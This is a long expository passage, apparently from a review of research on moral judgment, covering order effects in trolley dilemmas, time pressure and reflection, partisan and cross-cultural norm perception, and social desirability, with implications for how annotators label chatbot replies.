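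The low kappas can't all be attributed to poor prediction, however, because Pandita and colleagues' reanalysis found little agreement within any group about the members' own reactions. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.21 for Independents, 0.18 for Democrats and 0.14 for Republicans. Perhaps six or seven Democrats judged each comment, so one person's answer could easily change the majority. On guns, members of the same group agreed no better than chance about their own reactions, so accurate predictions would have been surprising. Annotators also earned ten cents a comment regardless of how well they predicted, unlike Krupka and Weber's participants.

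Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were worst at predicting others' reactions, while Pandita and colleagues concluded that Democrats were. The first paper compared majority answers and based its ranking mainly on the general comments, where Democrats predicted Independents' reactions better than Republicans did (0.43 against 0.37). The second used measures based on individual ratings from the whole collection. In the first paper, the order was reversed on abortion (−0.04 for Democrats against 0.18 for Republicans), so the mix of topics may explain some of the disagreement. The data don't support a general claim that one party understands others better.

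### Personal choices and perceived norms in five countries

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about everyday manners instead of offense. They collected 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios. In one example from their materials, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can finish the meal, as custom requires, or leave a little on the plate, as the guest prefers. For each scenario, participants said what they would personally do and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

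The table gives the share of answers that favoured the guest's or other actor's preference over the custom.

| Participants' country | "What would you do?" | "What would most people consider appropriate?" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

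Brazilians were thus more willing to depart from custom themselves than to say that most people would find this appropriate, while South Africans showed the opposite pattern. Borah and colleagues suggest that people with a negative gap may choose the polite action even when they don't think others require it. In their statistical model, the difference between the two questions was modest overall but varied significantly by country. If the 200 participants were spread evenly, each country had only 40, so a gap as small as the British one could easily be due to chance. The average gap could also be small because many individuals had gaps in opposite directions that cancelled out.

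People answering "What would you do?" report an intention, so the study reveals less about personal moral judgments than its terms might suggest. None of the gaps shows how far people's views of right and wrong differ from the views they attribute to others. To measure that difference, researchers would have to ask both "Is it wrong?" and "Would most people call it wrong?"

Participants also read in the instructions that one option followed the local expectation, but between 19% and 41% of answers to the question about most people favoured the other option. Some participants may have doubted the stated custom, as readers doubted that Julie and Mark would come to no harm, and others may have thought a reasonable host would make an exception.

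Participants agreed with one another least when the scenario took place in their own country. Borah and colleagues think this is because people see more variety in a culture they know well. If so, the respondents who know a group least may give the most uniform answers about what "most people" in it think.

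## Time pressure, mental load and forced reflection

The schoolteacher first felt that the nurse had been kind, and decided only after some thought that the lie was wrong. If many people are like her, a survey's results should depend on how long respondents think. Those who are rushed or distracted should mostly report a first reaction, while those who have to wait or give reasons should mostly report a considered verdict. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to one condition or the other and comparing their answers.

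The comparison is informative only if time pressure and mental load limit people's thinking and change nothing else. But someone with a few seconds to answer may misread the story, and someone who has to wait a minute may not spend it thinking about the story. Quick answers can also involve some thought, as Malle's estimate for blame judgments suggests.

### Hurry and distraction in sacrificial dilemmas

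Most of these experiments test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment. According to the theory, people have a quick emotional reaction against pushing a stranger into a trolley's path to save five people, and they approve only if slower reasoning overrides it. Psychologists call the approving answer utilitarian, because it favours the outcome in which fewest people die. Anything that hinders reasoning should therefore make utilitarian answers slower or rarer.

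Greene and colleagues (2008) gave 82 students dilemmas of this kind with and without added mental load. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* explains that the text of each dilemma appeared character by character above a moving stream of digits, and that students under load also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports that load slowed utilitarian answers but did not change the speed of the others. Load did not noticeably change how many students gave each answer. The experiment therefore suggests that approving of the sacrifice takes more effort, but a dataset that recorded only the answers would show no clear effect.

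Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and Moral Judgment*, found that students who had to answer quickly gave fewer utilitarian answers than students who could take their time, but only in dilemmas like the one about pushing the stranger, where the agent harms someone directly and people disagree about whether that is acceptable. In the first experiment, 67 students had either seconds or minutes to respond. In the second, 80 students received instructions either to answer quickly and intuitively or to take their time.

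Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, used much larger samples and found no significant effect of time pressure or mental load. The 543 participants under time pressure gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for the 559 who had to wait, although the theory predicts fewer utilitarian answers under time pressure. In a separate experiment with 311 participants, those under mental load gave fewer utilitarian answers, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not significant.

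### Sixty-eight studies combined

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined the results of 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies used mental load or deadlines. Others used instructions or puzzles meant to make people think, or tiring experiences such as sleep deprivation. Rehren included only judgments about what someone should do or what is acceptable, and left out studies that asked "Would you do it?"

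The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction the theory predicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. An effect of that size would move the result of a yes-or-no question from 50% to between 52% and 53%. The estimate may be too high, because small studies with contrary results seem to be missing from the published literature. One correction for the missing studies reduced it to −0.02. Another reduced it to −0.11, though that method tends to overcorrect.

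Defenders of the theory can reply that many of the experiments may have failed to change how people thought. Nearly half of the results came from studies that did not check this. Where researchers checked and concluded that the change had occurred, the average effect was 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21. That gives the theory a little support, but the most common check only compared response times, which can show that people answered sooner but not that they reasoned less. Greene and colleagues have also argued that only dilemmas that involve direct harm and divide opinion can test the theory properly. Among studies that used only such dilemmas, the average effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

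People can also give the utilitarian answer without caring about the greater good. Someone who feels little aversion to killing might approve of pushing the stranger whatever the benefit. To separate the two motives, some researchers add cases in which the harmful act would do more damage than it prevents. People who care about outcomes should reject these acts, while people who don't mind harm may still accept them. Rehren combined 12 studies that used this method to measure concern for outcomes. The estimated effect of thinking was 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23, so thinking may strengthen that concern slightly or not at all.

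Results varied considerably between studies, and an average near zero doesn't rule out an effect in some settings. For example, the average was 0.15 among students, although Rehren knows of no version of the theory that predicts a larger effect for them. Still, giving people plenty of time to consider a trolley case, rather than hurrying them, probably won't change a poll's percentages much.

### Two answers from the same person

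Similar percentages in two groups do not show that individuals keep their first answers. If a tenth of respondents change from "wrong" to "not wrong" on reflection, and another tenth change the other way, the percentages stay the same although a fifth of them have changed their minds. Researchers need two answers from each person to detect these changes.

Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, collected both answers in four studies. Their two-response method works as follows:

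1. The participant memorises a pattern of dots.
2. While still remembering the pattern, the participant answers a dilemma before a deadline.
3. The dilemma appears again without the dots or the deadline, and the participant answers after as much thought as they like.

In more than 70% of the cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer had been utilitarian too. If utilitarian answers came from reasoning that corrects a first reaction, the first answer should usually have been the opposite one.

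An invented group of 100 people shows what such a figure covers.

| First answer | Finally approve of the sacrifice | Finally reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 32 | 6 |
| Reject | 8 | 54 |

Of the 40 people who approve in the end, 32 (80%) approved from the start. Fourteen people changed their answer, but approval rose only from 38% to 40%. An experiment comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one would probably miss these changes.

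The method could make first answers look more settled than they are. Participants may repeat their first answer because they want to seem consistent, or because they see no point in thinking about the same dilemma twice. And if people guessed under pressure, half of the first answers would match the final ones by chance, so 70% is only 20 points above chance. But even with guessing, the result doesn't fit the idea that people start by rejecting the sacrifice, because then fewer than half of those who finally approved should have approved at first.

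In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) tested whether people who refuse to sacrifice someone to save a greater number also intuitively count the greater number as a reason to do it. They compared ordinary dilemmas with versions in which the objection to the sacrifice and the greater number favour the same answer. People who refused to sacrifice anyone were less confident when the two considerations conflicted, even under mental load. This fits Knobe's proposal that one person can have two intuitions about a case. It also means that a quick answer can already be the result of a conflict, so a researcher who hurries people may record the stronger of two intuitions rather than the only one they had.

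Greene has accepted part of this criticism, concluding in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision". The question is now whether the two answers come from different processes, even if both can be fast. The original division into a fast verdict and a slow one, which was the useful part of the theory for interpreting surveys, has held up worst.

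A slower answer is also not necessarily a better one. De Neys (2020) criticises the assumption that deliberate thinking is correct by definition in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*. If the schoolteacher had thought for longer and talked herself into the opposite view, a philosopher could still think that her first answer was right.

### Whether fast answers are more sincere

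For over a century, psychologists have asked people to answer quickly to find out what they think before they can censor themselves. The method assumes that people need time to make their answers look good. Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler (2019), in *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, tested whether time pressure makes people describe themselves more or less favorably.

In one study, researchers asked 1,500 Americans whether ten statements were true of them, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". Few people could honestly claim all ten virtues, so a high score suggests that someone is flattering themselves. Half of the participants had to answer each question within 11 seconds, and the rest had to take longer than that. The hurried group gave an average of 5.07 flattering answers out of ten, and the slower group gave 4.72. A second study with another 1,500 people found a similar difference,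 4.89 against 4.61. In a further comparison, people with no time instructions scored about the same as people who had to go slowly, so the difference seems to come from hurrying people rather than from slowing them down.

Random ticking would also bring the average close to five out of ten, so the researchers needed to rule it out. Random answers would have weakened the relationships between responses to different statements, but those relationships were equally strong in both groups.

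Most people believe that they are good deep down. Protzko and colleagues tested whether hurried people give flattering answers because they sincerely describe this deeper self instead of their actual conduct. If so, those who believe most firmly in a good inner self should give especially flattering answers when hurried. They measured this belief by asking whether characters who suddenly began to behave well or badly were being true to themselves. Stronger belief was associated with more flattering answers only among people who had to take their time. The researchers conclude that hurried people fall back on a habit of presenting themselves well, which they have learned because looking good to others usually benefits them.

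Another possible explanation is that hurried respondents don't have time to remember. To admit that you have deliberately hurt someone's feelings, you have to recall an occasion when you did, and five seconds may not be enough. In that case the hurried answers are sincere but mistaken. On either explanation, the researcher does not get a more candid account of people by hurrying them. The same may be true when respondents judge the nurse's lie. A hurried respondent could call it "wrong" because "lying is wrong" is the respectable thing to say and comes to mind at once, while the more personal thought that they would have wanted to hear the lie themselves takes longer. However, the experiment did not test judgments about other people's acts, and the effect was only about a third of a point out of ten.

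Time limits also cause problems when participants miss them. An earlier experiment had suggested that people share more money when they decide quickly. When several laboratories repeated it, about 65% of participants missed the time limits, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*. Hurried people were more cooperative when the researchers excluded those participants, but there was little or no difference when they counted everyone. Excluding people undoes the random assignment, because those who can decide within the limit may differ from those who can't, for instance by already having a firm view. Protzko and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping everyone in their originally assigned group for the analysis, even though only 43% of the slow group took as long as instructed.

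### Whether a minute's thought changes the answer

Other experiments try to make people think more instead of less. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, used three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants who solved the puzzles before reading sacrificial dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers than those who solved them afterwards. The main sample had only 92 people. Those who did better on the puzzles also tended to be more utilitarian, but Cova and colleagues later found almost no such relationship among 316 people (a correlation of 0.08).

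The second experiment used the story of Julie and Mark. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when participants had extra time to think before answering. Reflection may therefore matter most when people have something new to consider.

*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested a common defence of traditional philosophy, which holds that surveys collect snap judgments while philosophers rely on careful ones. If that is right, people who think carefully should answer differently, and their answers should move towards the ones most philosophers accept. The five experiments used four cases and had just over 1,800 participants, who were given no new arguments. In one case, Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped days ago. Most philosophers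 deny that she knows the time, but many other people say she does.

The researchers tried four ways of encouraging reflection:

- Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds, which in most of the experiments was about twice the time needed to read the case.
- Some expected double pay for the "right" answer.
- Some learned in advance that they would have to explain their answer in detail.
- Some solved a mathematical puzzle first.

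Kneer and colleagues count a difference in two of 18 comparisons with people who just read the case and answered. Both came from one experiment on the clock case, where people promised extra pay or asked for reasons were *more* likely to say that Wanda knows the time. Only the effect of pay was significant on its own, and an earlier experiment on the same case tended in the opposite direction, so chance may explain both differences. People who chose to take longer did not answer differently.

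The experiments could have missed small effects, but a small effect would not have closed the gap between the public and philosophers. In one case, an unsure student gets an exam answer right. Over 80% of the control group said she knew the answer, while only about 30% said she believed it. Most philosophers think you can't know something without believing it.

Kneer and colleagues suggest that reflection changes people's answers when they can see that they were wrong by their own standards, as in the bat-and-ball problem. When people are confident and see no mistake, they use the time to look for reasons for what they already think. So an annotator who has to justify calling the nurse's lie wrong may give a better explanation but the same label. The explanation would not show how the annotator reached the verdict, which is also the main worry about interviews.

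*Does reflection reduce the epistemic side-effect effect?* (2026) examines another of the four cases, in which people are more likely to say that a film executive knew how a policy would affect films when it would make them worse than when it would make them better. The paper reports three experiments designed to reduce mistakes, in which participants saw both versions together, solved reflection puzzles or read an explanation of the effect. It presents its results as a challenge to the view that the difference is merely an error.

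Philosophers can reply that they had more demanding kinds of reflection in mind. Kauppinen requires dialogue, and Ludwig wants judgments that rest only on conceptual competence. A minute alone with a vignette doesn't provide the first or ensure the second. Kneer and colleagues admit that they did not test these kinds of reflection.

They answer that philosophers don't usually judge cases that way either. Readers of a famous thought experiment typically reach a verdict first and compare it with other cases later. They also object to defining reflection so that it excludes the influences that experimenters have found. Defenders of careful discussion should provide evidence that it removes those influences.

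The second demand is reasonable, but the experiments do not settle the effect of long discussion. None of the four cases is about right and wrong, and in a conversation respondents can hear considerations they would not have thought of alone, but they may also feel pressured. When Royzman and colleagues' interviewer argued with students about Julie and Mark, the students dropped reasons they still believed. An hour's discussion of the nurse might lead respondents to think more carefully or to defer to the interviewer. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare results from different interviewers arguing for different conclusions.

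### Ten minutes of ranking, then thirty-five of choices

Developers usually collect preferences among chatbot replies through quick comparisons. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, studied what happens when annotators then spend longer on the choices behind the replies. Their tool, the conceptual multiverse, uses a language model to set out those choices as a tree whose branches lead to different answers. Suppose a landlord asks how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease. The first question is whether the landlord wants a lawful way to end the tenancy or an illegal eviction. Later questions concern what harm an answer could do, whether to refuse and how to word the reply.

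Five computer science graduate students each picked a controversial or risky request from CoVal, a dataset of public views on how AI should behave. They took about ten minutes to rank four replies, and wrote down their ideal answer and the factors an assistant should consider. They then spent about thirty-five minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Afterward, the researchers asked whether the students' ideal answers or factors had changed.

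Two of the five changed their ideal answer. One had wanted the assistant to answer a question about skin-whitening products by first pointing out that they promote a harmful beauty standard. This student now preferred to start with the history and the market, then ask what the user wanted to explore. The other had wanted the assistant to answer "Is homosexuality a sin?" by asking which religious tradition the user meant, and now added a neutral overview as a second ideal answer. The remaining three kept their answers but added reasons, factors or an offer of help.

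One of those three students changed their mind twice. The request was to polish an essay that called European colonisation a blessing for indigenous people. The student first wanted to refuse, then thought polishing it would be fine for a class exercise, and finally went back to refusing because people could use that excuse to get around the rule. A dataset would contain the same label before and after, although the student had considered and rejected an exception in between. After thinking more, three students became more confident and two became less confident. One of those two said that gaining clarity had made them less sure.

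The second task may also have changed the question. One student said that ranking was mostly about "what would I prefer?", while the tree required imagining what other people might want. Yet the instructions had asked all five from the start to think of an assistant for many kinds of people. In the longer task, this student may have judged what would suit others instead of developing the same personal preference further.

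Two of the five participants changed their ideal answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Ye and colleagues name the small sample as their main limitation. Everyone did the ranking before using the tree, and no comparison group spent the extra thirty-five minutes on something else. The students might have changed their answers because they saw the underlying choices, because they had more time, because they adopted ideas the language model suggested, or because a researcher who had built the tool asked whether anything had changed. A larger study could have one group spend another thirty-five minutes on the four original replies and a second group answer again after a break. If as many people in those groups changed their ideal answers, the tree would not explain the changes.

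## Order and context in a series of cases

Surveys and annotation projects usually include several cases. Someone who judges the nurse's lie may have just read about a clerk who short-changes a blind customer, and may judge the nurse differently because of it. To test for this, researchers randomly assign participants to groups that read identically worded cases in different orders. If the groups judge a case differently, the difference must come from the order or from chance. Judgments from people who read a case first also provide a baseline, because no other case has influenced them.

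### Pushing before switching

In an early experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), participants rated how much they agreed with several sacrifices, on a scale from −5 to +5. Agreement with diverting a trolley from five people onto one averaged 2.9 when that case came first, but only 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which killing a healthy person would save five dying ones. The order hardly affected ratings of the medical cases.

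Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed the same asymmetry in other studies. In one, by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged it first, and 78% did when they had just judged pushing a man in front of it. Slightly under half accepted pushing, whichever case came first. Wiegmann and colleagues proposed that order affects how people judge an act only when they normally accept that act and have just judged one they reject.

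In one experiment, 50 people read about five ways a railway employee called Karl could save three workers at the cost of one life. They rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). The researchers arranged the cases so that each differed only slightly from the next. Half of the participants started with pushing a person off a bridge and worked towards flipping a switch, and the other half read the cases in reverse order. For the baseline, another 100 students each judged a single case.

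| Case | Mean when judged alone | Mean in series starting with the switch | Mean in series starting with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trapdoor | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| "Redirect" | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| "Run Over" | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

The order of the cases reversed the majority verdict on the switch. Of the 25 people who judged the switch case first, 17 thought Karl should flip the switch, and of the 25 who judged it last, 17 thought he should not.

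Twenty of the people who started with the push rejected it, and only three of them went on to approve of the switch. Of the 17 people who started with the switch and approved of it, 11 went on to disapprove of the push. People who started with the switch therefore often distinguished between the two acts, while people who started with the push mostly condemned both.

The trapdoor case did not quite fit the proposed pattern, because its rating fell even though people who judged it alone were slightly against it on average. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that, for this to happen, a case need only be less objectionable than the one before it. They also suspect that the effect was unusually strong because the steps between cases were small and participants never saw an obvious place to draw a line, but they did not vary the steps to test this.

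The difference for the switch is about 0.95 standard deviations, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had 25 people. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) repeated the comparison with 162 people, using only the push and switch cases, and found a difference of 0.60 for the switch. The push again received about the same rating in either order.

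### Philosophers who know the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, though one might expect people who teach these dilemmas to resist such effects.

They then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged the switch case and either the push case or a version in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

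| Case | Mean when first | Mean when second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Order affected judgments of the switch case most, but it also affected the other two cases, which people judged less harshly when they came after the switch case. This contradicts the idea that order cannot change judgments of acts people normally reject. Wiegmann and colleagues had too few participants to detect shifts this small.

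Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other academics. The effect was no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine discussed below, or the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion. These comparisons among philosophers were less precise because the groups were smaller.

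Regina Rini has pointed out that this is puzzling, because philosophers who have discussed a case for years should remember their verdict, and a memory shouldn't depend on which case came first. Perhaps many of them had never settled on a verdict, or had given different ones on different occasions. Those who reported a stable opinion may also have been reluctant to admit that they lacked one in their own field. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about moral philosophers.

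Order may also change the principles that philosophers accept, though this is less clear. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. It would explain why pushing is worse than switching, since only pushing uses the victim's body to stop the trolley. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers in the first study endorsed the doctrine if they had seen the switch first, compared with 46% if they had seen the push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers chose a principle to justify verdicts that the order had influenced.

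The second study did not replicate this. Endorsement was 59% when the switch came first and 62% when it came second, and the confidence interval excluded an effect as large as the earlier 16 points. But the setting had changed, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a fair comparison. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that responses to another principle depended on which cases people had read. Of the philosophers who had read about the lever, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several is morally *better* than doing so less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push.

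### Feeling, consistency and new information

We can't tell from the answers alone why the order matters. One explanation, associated with Greene, is that the aversion to pushing someone lingers and makes flipping the switch feel worse too. If so, the effect should occur only when the first case is upsetting, and it should also extend to other cases that follow.

A second explanation is that people want their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just refused to let one person die to save five may see no good reason to allow it in the next case, even if flipping the switch in that case still seems fine. If so, the effect should be stronger between similar cases, and it should disappear if people read the first case without judging it.

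Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that consistency could produce the asymmetry because people feel they need a reason to forbid something, but seldom to permit it. People who judge the push first may therefore adopt a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also forbids flipping the switch. If they judge the switch first, they may never form a rule.

A third possibility is that the first case gives people information, or changes what they think the researcher is asking. Horne and Livengood (2017) distinguish genuine order effects, which researchers can measure only after people have seen every case, from "updating effects", in which people judge a later case in light of an earlier one. Updating can be reasonable, since reading about the push might remind someone that flipping the switch also kills a person. Alternatively, respondents may think the second question is about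 whether the two cases differ, the interpretation Cullen's lead-in was meant to prevent. If information is the cause, the effect should shrink when people read all the cases before judging any.

Wiegmann and Waldmann propose one way the first case could direct attention. In the push case, the act leads to the victim's death, and the death leads to the rescue. In the switch case, the act leads separately to a death and to a rescue. In their theory, people who start with the push case follow the path from act to death, then easily find the same path in the switch case. People who start with the switch case focus instead on the path from act to rescue, which they cannot find in the push case without going through the death.

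Mihailov and colleagues describe a test that provides evidence against lingering emotion as an explanation for order effects. Wiegmann and Waldmann paired the standard push case with one in which someone pushes five people out of a train's path, and the train then kills another person further along the track. They found no order effect, but if aversion from the first push had lingered, it should have affected the second judgment.

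Mihailov and colleagues also replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to break five cups, and someone can divert it towards one cup. In the other, someone can save five cups by throwing one at a toy truck. The 311 participants judged whether one cup *should* be broken. They found diverting the train less acceptable if they had judged the throw first (by 0.45 standard deviations), and throwing a cup more acceptable if they had judged the diversion first (by 0.27). Few people are distressed by a broken teacup, so order effects evidently don't require strong emotion. But the theory about causal paths doesn't predict an effect in both directions either. A wish to be consistent could explain it, if people have no firm view about either case and stay close to their first answer.

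In all of these experiments, participants judged the first case before they read the second. Researchers could separate consistency from the other two explanations by having some participants read the push case without judging it. If these participants still judged the switch more harshly, consistency could not be the reason, because they would have no earlier answer to match.

How to interpret the answers depends on why the order affects them. If the feeling from the first case lingers, the switch actually seems worse to respondents. If they are trying to be consistent, the switch may seem the same to them even though they answer differently. And if the first case made them notice something they had overlooked, their later answer may be closer to a considered verdict than the one they would have given without it.

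### How many judgments depend on the frame

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses order effects, together with effects of wording, to argue against relying on moral intuitions. He calls both kinds framing effects and means by an intuition a kind of belief. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people form intuitions in unreliable circumstances, and ought to know this, those intuitions need support from other beliefs.
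2. Intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where framing affects them.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances, and people ought to know this.
4. So in those circumstances moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, objects to the second step. A statistically significant effect can be small, so the important question is how often framing determines what a person believes. Demaree-Cotton estimates this from the difference between groups. In one experiment, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the participants who first read the version in which the buyer is a stranger, 88% judged the lie worse when the buyer was a friend, compared with 66% of those who first read about the friend. On this estimate, the order determined 22% of the judgments, and the other 78% would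 have been the same either way.

Averaged over the significant effects in the studies Demaree-Cotton reviews, about 80% of judgments would have been the same under either framing. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable risk of error is 45%. Demaree-Cotton tentatively concludes that 80% is reliable enough for people to trust an intuition until they find a reason not to. The risk of error from framing is lower than 20%, because a person whose answer depends on the order is presumably right in one of the two orders. If each order is equally likely, framing guarantees errors in only about 10% of judgments, though people can also be wrong in both orders.

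However, the difference between groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the order, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For the car seller, the figures of 88% and 66% mean that anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could answer differently in the other order. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers therefore need to give the same people both versions. They did so for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even people who keep their verdict when the order changes may hold it more or less strongly.

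Several influences may also act at once. If three independent influences each decided 20% of judgments, about 49% would depend on at least one of them (1 − 0.8³). Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this possibility but knows of no study that measures the combined effect. Most of the experiments used difficult dilemmas, however, so order may matter less for everyday questions that people have firm views on. The evidence is a good reason to distrust a single verdict on a case like the switch, but gives much less reason to doubt that short-changing a blind customer is wrong.

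### Order in annotation batches

Annotators often label many items in one sitting, so earlier items have many chances to influence later labels. If every annotator sees the items in the same order, they may all label a mild case more harshly because it follows a shocking one. Their agreement would then look like evidence about the case, even though it partly reflects the order.

Randomising the order separately for each annotator prevents the same neighbours from always affecting the same item and spreads the effects of tiredness over all the items. But it does not make people judge each item on its own. The figures from Wiegmann and colleagues illustrate the difference, if we assume that annotators would respond to the switch case like the participants in that small experiment and that a majority of three annotators decides the label.

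| How annotators see the switch case | Chance that one annotator disapproves | Chance that the majority label is "disapprove" |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 32% | 24% |
| Always last, after the push and the other cases | 68% | 76% |
| Each annotator gets one of the two orders at random | 50% | 50% |

Randomising the order gives 50% disapproval of the switch case, halfway between the results for the two orders, whereas only 32% disapprove when they judge it first. Adding annotators would make the 50% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 32%. The result also depends on the other items in the batch. If a developer added many shocking items, a larger share of annotators would judge the switch case after one of them, and disapproval could rise even with a random order. The same item may therefore get different labels in two batches even if the annotators hold the same views.

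Developers also cannot correct for order effects by subtracting a standard amount, because the effects do not always run in the same direction. Demaree-Cotton's table includes two pairs of cases from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study that compare taking something a person needs to survive with failing to give it. For oxygen, 17% of philosophers rated the two cases equally if they read about the taking first, and 29% did if they read about the failure to give first. For a life vest, the corresponding figures were 38% and 25%.

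A written rule may not remove order effects either. Mihailov and colleagues asked some participants whether the person in each trolley case had broken the rule not to kill. Participants who judged the push first were somewhat more likely to say that flipping the switch broke the rule, but the difference of 0.29 standard deviations narrowly missed statistical significance. In the teacup cases, which used a household rule against breaking the cups, order made no detectable difference among 333 people. The previous item might therefore still influence annotators who apply a policy to the nurse's lie, most plausibly where the policy leaves room for interpretation.

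A project can measure how earlier cases influence later labels if it stores the order in which each annotator saw the items. Developers can then compare the labels an item receives after mild cases with those it receives after severe ones. They can also show each item first to a few randomly chosen annotators, which provides a baseline that shuffling alone does not. This requires more annotators or sessions, because each annotator can supply only one such label per session, and a short break may not remove the influence of earlier items.

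## Looking good and guessing what the researcher wants

Respondents know somebody will read their answers. Suppose a hospital's ethics office asks staff whether a nurse was wrong to lie to a dying patient, and three people who have told similar lies all tick "wrong". A porter thinks the lie was fine but doesn't want the office to consider him dishonest. A junior doctor assumes the office wants support for a stricter honesty policy and answers accordingly. A chaplain sincerely believes he disapproves of such lies, because he thinks of himself as a very honest man and has forgotten the ones he told.

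The porter edited his answer, the doctor responded to demand characteristics (cues that let respondents guess a study's purpose), and the chaplain reported what he believes. The term "social desirability" can cover both the porter's answer and the chaplain's, but they call for different remedies. A guarantee of secrecy might change the porter's answer, and a more neutral description of the survey might change the doctor's. Neither would change the chaplain's, which may not need correcting because it is his judgment, even if it flatters him. Hurrying him probably wouldn't help, because hurried people in Protzko and colleagues' experiments described themselves more favorably.

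### The reward for refusing a sacrifice

People have a reason to edit their moral answers because others judge them by those answers. In experiments reported in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016), participants learned whether someone had endorsed pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save five people. They rated a person who refused the sacrifice as more moral and more trustworthy than one who endorsed it. They also played a trust game, in which a player can hand over money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to give back. In a version played for real money, participants handed 59% of their allowance to a partner who had refused the sacrifice and 40% to one who had endorsed it. Each of the 144 participants in that version played with only one kind of partner, so they had little reason to suspect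 that the researchers were comparing the two.

Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves showed no clear preference for either partner. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 930 people, in which the audience's own view mattered even more. Both those who rejected the sacrifice and those who accepted it favoured people who shared their view. In the paper's pilot study, the usual preference for people who reject the sacrifice reversed when the dilemma was whether to flood a small town to save a larger one. A respondent who wants to seem trustworthy therefore has to guess who will read the answer and what that reader thinks of the case.

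The good reputation may also be undeserved. In an experiment in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, people who refused to drop someone through a trapdoor to save others seemed more trustworthy than people who accepted the sacrifice, but they were not actually more trustworthy. Respondents still have an incentive to refuse, since they benefit from seeming trustworthy even if they are not.

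### Public and private answers

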